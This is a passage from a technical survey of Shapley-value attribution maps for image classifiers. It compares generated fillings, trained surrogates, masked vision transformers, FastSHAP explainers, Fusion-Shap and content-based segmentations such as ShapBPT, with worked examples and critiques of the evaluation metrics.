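Frye and colleagues also cite two earlier image methods that follow the data distribution but do not use Shapley values. Chang and colleagues (2019) explain classifiers by generating counterfactual images, and Agarwal, Schonfeld and Nguyen (2019) remove features with a generative model. More recent work can use diffusion models, which Blücher and colleagues list among the fillings in current benchmarks. A diffusion model fills a gap with noise, then removes it in many small steps, adjusting the content to fit its surroundings.

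Diffusion models produce much more convincing pictures than a small autoencoder, but each completion takes many runs of a large network. With 50 steps per completion, ten completions per coalition and 500 coalitions, one map would take 250,000 runs of the generator and 5,000 of the classifier. A fixed baseline would take 500 runs of the classifier and would not need a generator.

A pretrained generator also reflects the images it was trained on. If those show foxes mainly on grass, while the classifier's data show them mainly in snow, the completions will be realistic but will follow the wrong conditional distribution.

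#### When the generator redraws the object

A good generator can restore what the calculation is supposed to remove. Suppose a photograph of an Arctic fox has two segments, the head and the tail, and the classifier outputs 1 if the picture contains an Arctic fox's head and 0 otherwise. One in ten pictures in the data shows an Arctic fox, and the tail never appears without the head. The two segments are redundant because the generator can infer the whole animal from either one.

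| Filling | None known | Head only | Tail only | Both | Value of head | Value of tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Perfect generator | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Generator with errors | 0.1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The classifier uses only the head, but with a perfect generator the head gets no more credit than the tail. Whenever the tail is known, the generator draws a new fox head, so adding the real one doesn't change the classifier's output. If five segments each revealed the fox, whichever was added first would get the full 0.9, and each would have a Shapley value of 0.18 when averaged over all orders. The exact conditional rule gives the same result, so a better generator would not change it.

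In the last row, the generator draws a red fox's head beside the tail in 30 per cent of its completions. This mistake moves 0.15 of the attribution from the tail to the head, although the photograph and the classifier have not changed. The map comes closer to what the classifier uses only because the generator is worse. Someone who saw only the map could not tell the classifier's behaviour from the generator's.

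Grey does best in this example because the imaginary classifier ignores grey squares. Real classifiers often do not.

### Learning the payoffs directly

Frye and colleagues' second method never produces a completed picture. They train a surrogate g, which receives the known pixels of an image, again with −1 for the absent ones, and predicts the classifier's output for the complete image. The classifier f itself runs only on complete, real images. Training minimises the squared error

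$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_y\,\bigl|f_y(x)-g_y(x_S)\bigr|^2$$

where y is a class, all classes count equally, and the coalitions S come up as often as they do in the Shapley formula.

To see why this gives the conditional value function, take all the images that share the same known pixels x_S. The surrogate must give the same output g for all of them, because it receives the same input. For one class, its average error is

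$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-g)^2\mid x_S\bigr]=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(f(X)\mid x_S\bigr)+\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid x_S]-g\bigr)^2$$

The surrogate g cannot affect the variance. The other term is zero only if g equals the average output for the images that fit the known pixels, which is the conditional value function. For example, if two equally common images fit the known pixels and the classifier outputs 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other, the best prediction is 0.6, which leaves an unavoidable mean squared error of 0.09.

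Frye and colleagues used the same error measure to compare the surrogate with splicing and the generator. For the drug-use data, they also estimated the lowest possible error by matching people on the known features.

| Data | Splicing | Generator | Surrogate | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | Unknown |
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |

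The digit errors are averages over ten classes. If a classifier always gives one digit a probability of 1, a surrogate that always gives every digit a probability of 0.1 would have an error of 0.09. Splicing has half that error, and the trained surrogate has just over a tenth of it.

Both methods' errors include the same unavoidable variance, so the difference between the errors shows how much further one method is from the conditional payoffs. On the digits, splicing's error is 0.0327 higher than the surrogate's, so splicing's payoffs differ from the conditional payoffs by a root mean square of at least 0.18 per class (the square root of 0.0327). The generator's payoffs differ by at least 0.12. On the drug-use data, the generator removed about half of splicing's avoidable error, and the surrogate removed almost all of it.

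When Frye and colleagues trained each method ten times, the surrogate's error on the digits varied by 0.0001 and the generator's by 0.0005. The surrogate also needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations for the same precision, because it outputs the average directly. But the generator depends only on the data, so it can be reused for many classifiers, whereas each classifier needs its own surrogate.

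This score favours the conditional rule by construction, so it cannot show that the rule is the right one. It does compare the generator and the surrogate fairly, since both try to estimate the conditional payoffs. But both were small networks from 2020, so the result does not show how a modern image generator would compare.

The surrogate is also a different model from the classifier we want to explain. It has to predict from partial images, so it may use features that the classifier doesn't use, such as the snow around a fox.

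Even the total of the Shapley values can be slightly wrong. If the classifier gives a complete photograph 0.90 and the surrogate gives it 0.85, the Shapley values explain the surrogate's 0.85. A dishonest developer can also tamper with the surrogate, as Yeh and colleagues did in their census experiment.

### Networks that accept missing patches

Jain and colleagues left out a vision transformer's tokens for the absent patches instead of filling those patches in. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) applied this idea to Shapley values in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*.

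Each attention layer of a transformer updates every token with a weighted average of information from the others, using weights that a softmax function computes from raw scores. Covert and colleagues set the scores of absent patches to a large negative number before the softmax, which makes their weights practically zero. The remaining patches then receive no information from the absent ones, so the method doesn't need grey squares, which could themselves affect the prediction.

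Most transformers train on complete pictures, so an input with half its patches missing is still unlike their training data. Covert and colleagues found that training with randomly hidden patches is important for a model to handle partial pictures properly. There are two ways to do this training.

One method is to hide patches while training the classifier. Its output for a partial picture then estimates the probability of each class given the visible patches. This removes the need for a surrogate, and the payoffs describe behaviour that the classifier learned. But the method can't explain a classifier that somebody else has already trained on complete pictures. It may also change what the classifier relies on, since hiding the fox's head during training rewards a network for using the snow.

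The other method is to leave the classifier unchanged and fine-tune a copy of it as a surrogate. For each training picture, Covert and colleagues choose the number of visible patches uniformly at random from 0 to 196, then randomly select that many patches. The surrogate is therefore trained on nearly empty pictures as often as on nearly complete ones, which matches the weights in the Shapley formula.

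They minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's probabilities and the surrogate's instead of the squared error. The part of it that depends on the surrogate, averaged over all pictures with the same visible patches, is

$$-\sum_y \mathbb{E}[f_y(X)\mid x_S]\,\log g_y(x_S)$$

This loss is smallest when the surrogate's probabilities equal the classifier's average probabilities, so both losses have the same solution. *FW-Shapley* (2025), which quickly estimates weighted versions of Shapley values, trains its surrogate with the same loss.

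### Predicting the map in one run

With a surrogate, each payoff takes little compute, but a map still needs many payoffs. Covert and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP takes more than 100,000 samples to converge for a vision transformer with 196 patches. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) had already avoided this calculation by training another network, called an explainer, to output the whole map in a single run.

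Exact Shapley maps would be too expensive as training examples, so the explainer learns from the payoffs instead. Let φ_i be the value that it predicts for patch i of a picture. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

over many pictures, classes and coalitions. This is Kernel SHAP's regression with the same weights, except that a network predicts the coefficients from the picture instead of solving a new regression each time. If the values have to add up to the correct total, an ideal explainer with unlimited data would output the exact Shapley values.

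Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (ten of the ImageNet classes). The classifier and its surrogate were both ResNet-50s. They scored the attribution maps by the area under the deletion curve (exclusion, where lower is better) and the area under the insertion curve (inclusion, where higher is better).

| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion |
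|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, baseline of zeros | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Kernel SHAP, surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| FastSHAP, surrogate | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

The first two rows use the same estimation method, so comparing them shows the effect of replacing the baseline with a surrogate. All four scores improved, but the test measured accuracy with a third network, trained on randomly masked images in nearly the same way as the surrogate. This gave maps based on the surrogate an advantage, much as a test that paints pixels black favors maps based on a black baseline.

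The methods in the last two rows estimate the same Shapley values, but one scores better on exclusion and the other on inclusion, so at least one must be some way from the exact values. Kernel SHAP's maps were visibly noisy. For the photographs, Jethani and colleagues did not force FastSHAP's values to add up to the change in output, so these maps may not satisfy the efficiency axiom.

Once trained, FastSHAP is much faster than Kernel SHAP. On one graphics processor, it explained 1,000 images in about 2.4 seconds. Kernel SHAP with a baseline of zeros took about 27 seconds for a single CIFAR-10 image and 65 seconds for one from Imagenette. But FastSHAP first needed 694 minutes of training for CIFAR-10 and 146 minutes for Imagenette. At these speeds, it saves time only for developers who need to explain more than about 1,530 CIFAR-10 images or 135 Imagenette images.

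A fast explainer can still rely on unrealistic images, because it can learn any value function. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, FastSHAP gave accurate estimates for a surrogate, the marginal rule and a fixed baseline. An explainer trained on pictures with grey squares would therefore reproduce their distortions in milliseconds. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* uses this flexibility to compare ways of representing absent features while keeping the estimation algorithm the same.

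#### How accurate is a learned explainer?

Covert and colleagues trained a vision transformer as the explainer and proved a limit on its error. If d is the number of patches, L the explainer's loss and L* the loss of the exact Shapley values, then the average distance between the predicted and exact maps is at most

$$\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(L-L^*)}\qquad\text{where } H_{d-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{d-1}$$

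For 196 patches, H is about 5.85. If the explainer's loss is 0.0001 above the minimum, the average distance is at most 0.034. Spread evenly over the patches, a distance of 0.034 would be an error of 0.0024 in each, about half the average patch value in a map that adds up to 1. Even a very small excess loss can therefore allow noticeable errors in individual patches.

In practice, nobody knows L*, because calculating it would require the exact Shapley values. The limit also applies to the Shapley values of the surrogate's payoffs, and doesn't measure how well the surrogate represents the classifier.

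Covert and colleagues compared their maps with attention-based, gradient-based and other removal-based explanations on Imagenette, bone X-rays and photographs of pets. They report that their maps performed best overall on several measures, including insertion, deletion and ROAR. The results are encouraging, but they depend on tests that themselves remove parts of the picture.

Even with realistic payoffs, a map can also make its chosen class look more likely than it is. Jethani and colleagues (2023) include FastSHAP among the methods with this problem and propose two alternatives, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, which are based on the change in the probabilities of all the classes together.

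### Treating hidden factors as players

Instead of asking what fills the gaps between pixels, one can stop using pixels as players. Chen and colleagues suggested rewriting a model in terms of independent underlying factors, and Fusion-Shap, the method that Hu and colleagues developed for radar images, attempts something similar. It works as follows:

1. Train StyleGAN2, a generative network, to turn a short code into a realistic radar image.
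2. Train a second network to find the code that reproduces a given image.
3. Treat each number in the code as a player and calculate its Shapley value. Every coalition now produces an image from the generator instead of a splice.
4. Transfer these values to the pixels. Each pixel gets a share of a number's value in proportion to how much the pixel changes when that number changes slightly.
5. Mix the resulting map with an ordinary SHAP map.

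The third step produces realistic images only if the generator works well for the new combinations of numbers. If the numbers in the code depend on one another, mixing the codes of two images can create a combination that did not occur in the generator's training. The method therefore still relies on an independence assumption, but about the numbers in the code rather than the features of the image.

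The fourth step causes a more basic problem. Suppose one number in the code controls the horizontal position of the bright disc in the drawing. Moving the disc slightly to the right brightens the pixels along its right edge, darkens those along its left edge and leaves the middle unchanged. If the position has a Shapley value of 0.4, one edge gets positive values and the other gets equally large negative ones, so the total is zero instead of 0.4. Hu and colleagues state that the transfer preserves the properties of Shapley values, but their formula preserves the total only if the average change per pixel is 1.

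The last step brings back the unrealistic inputs by mixing in the ordinary SHAP map. Hu and colleagues do this because the limited length of the code constrains the method, and changing that length means retraining the networks. The final map is α times the hidden-factor map plus 1 − α times the SHAP map. They choose α to keep the classifier's confidence high when the map is used to weight the image's pixels. Unless α is 1, the final map still contains some of SHAP's distortions.

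Hu and colleagues tested Fusion-Shap on MSTAR, a standard collection of radar images. They measured infidelity, which is how badly a map predicts the change in the classifier's output when the image changes, and sensitivity, which is how much the map itself changes when the image changes slightly. Lower is better for both. People also rated the explanations from 1 to 10.

| Method | Infidelity | Sensitivity | Human rating |
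|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.0009 | 3.42 | 5.70 |
| Fusion-Shap | 0.000071 | 2.13 | 5.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0000035 | 2.41 | 1.00 |

Fusion-Shap has the lowest sensitivity and the highest rating, though its rating is only 0.25 points above SHAP's. It does not have the lowest infidelity, although the paper claims it has the best result on all three measures. Its infidelity is about 13 times lower than SHAP's but 20 times higher than Grad-CAM's, an older method based on gradients.

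Grad-CAM's result also shows why low infidelity is weak evidence. People gave Grad-CAM the lowest possible rating despite its very low infidelity. If the test changes the image in ways that barely affect the output, a map of zeros predicts the change in output almost perfectly. The test also runs the classifier on altered images, which may be unrealistic.

### Choosing better segments

Other recent methods change the segments and keep a simple filling. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) bases the segments on the picture's content. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the lowest score, until one region covers the whole picture. The score is the squared range of colours multiplied by the area and the square root of the perimeter. The recorded merges form a tree, with large regions at the top and pixels at the bottom.

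The method works down this tree, splitting the region with the largest attribution, then the next largest, until it has used a fixed number of model runs, such as 100 or 1,000. A uniform sky may stay whole while the fox's head splits into smaller parts.

ShapBPT uses Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped players. When it evaluates a region inside one branch of the tree, every other branch is either wholly present or wholly absent. In a balanced tree with 16 patches, each patch's value is an average over 16 coalitions, compared with 32,768 for the ordinary Shapley value. The present and absent areas also form larger blocks, which should leave fewer artificial edges. However, Owen values generally differ from Shapley values, even with unlimited computing time.

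Removed regions still have to be filled with something, and Rashid and colleagues used uniform grey in their main ImageNet experiment. The resulting image can therefore be unrealistic even when the regions follow natural outlines, as when a fox's head appears alone on a grey background.

The ShapBPT paper reports better results for its method than for competing methods on several datasets and models. In one study, 20 people ranked four explanations of each picture by how helpful they were. ShapBPT came first in 51 per cent of the rankings and Grad-CAM in 33 per cent. Two of the paper's automatic measures compare the attribution map with the outline of the object, which favours segments that follow outlines whether or not the classifier does.

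In one experiment with a known answer, the model's output was the fraction of the object's pixels that were present. This is a fair test of whether the method can find the right region. But the model counts pixels instead of processing a picture, so the values used to fill in missing pixels could not affect its output.

MorphoSHAP, which uses nested dark and bright shapes, also fills absent areas with grey. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that it took an average of 0.13 seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 0.29 seconds for ShapBPT and 0.82 for Kernel SHAP with ordinary superpixels. Its insertion score on ImageNet was 0.876, compared with 0.792 for ShapBPT.

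These insertion scores are hard to compare. For MorphoSHAP, the test restores one shape at a time and hides the rest with the same grey used for the attribution. Suppose a picture has ten shapes, and the highest-ranked one covers 80 per cent of it. Restoring that shape also restores everything inside it, so the output might reach its maximum after one step out of ten. The area under the curve would then be 0.95, even though the map had hardly narrowed down which part of the picture mattered. A method that restores small patches would need many more steps to restore the same 80 per cent of the picture.

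Prabhakaran and colleagues also asked 43 people to identify objects from pictures that showed only the highlighted parts. The participants were right 89.7 per cent of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7 per cent with Grad-CAM. This shows that people can recognise objects from the highlighted parts, but the classifier may rely on other parts.

Whole objects can be players too. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) describes a method for models that answer questions about pictures. The method masks combinations of objects and measures how similar each new answer is to the original one. Each object is either entirely visible or entirely masked, but the masks themselves can still affect the answer.

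Better segments can be combined with a better value function, since the Owen formula can use values from a surrogate instead of values from grey pictures. But the surrogate would need to be trained on images with whole segments hidden, because one trained on randomly hidden squares may do badly when a whole fox is missing.

### What each method costs

The timings below come from different classifiers and hardware, so only large differences between them mean much.

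| Method | Question answered | Training needed | Cost per image | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated fillings | How much does the region change the average output over plausible completions? | A generator for each kind of data | Several completions and classifier runs per coalition | The generator's errors enter the map, and redrawn objects share their credit with other regions |
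| Surrogate | How much does the region change the prediction of the classifier's output? | A surrogate for each classifier | One surrogate run per coalition; about 28 to 35 seconds with Kernel SHAP in the FastSHAP tests | The surrogate may use clues that the classifier ignores |
| Surrogate with a learned explainer | The same as for a surrogate | A surrogate and an explainer | One run; about 2 milliseconds for FastSHAP | The explainer adds errors that are hard to measure |
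| Classifier trained with missing patches | How much does the region change the classifier's own prediction from a partial picture? | The classifier itself, with patches hidden at random | One classifier run per coalition | It cannot explain a classifier trained only on complete pictures |
| Fusion-Shap | How much do the hidden factors that affect this region change the output? | A generator and a network that finds codes | Shapley values for the code, plus an ordinary SHAP map | The transfer to pixels can lose credit, and the SHAP map brings back unrealistic inputs |
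| ShapBPT and MorphoSHAP | How much does uncovering a natural region change the output? | None for the attribution itself | 0.29 and 0.13 seconds in the MorphoSHAP tests | The classifier still receives pictures with grey gaps |
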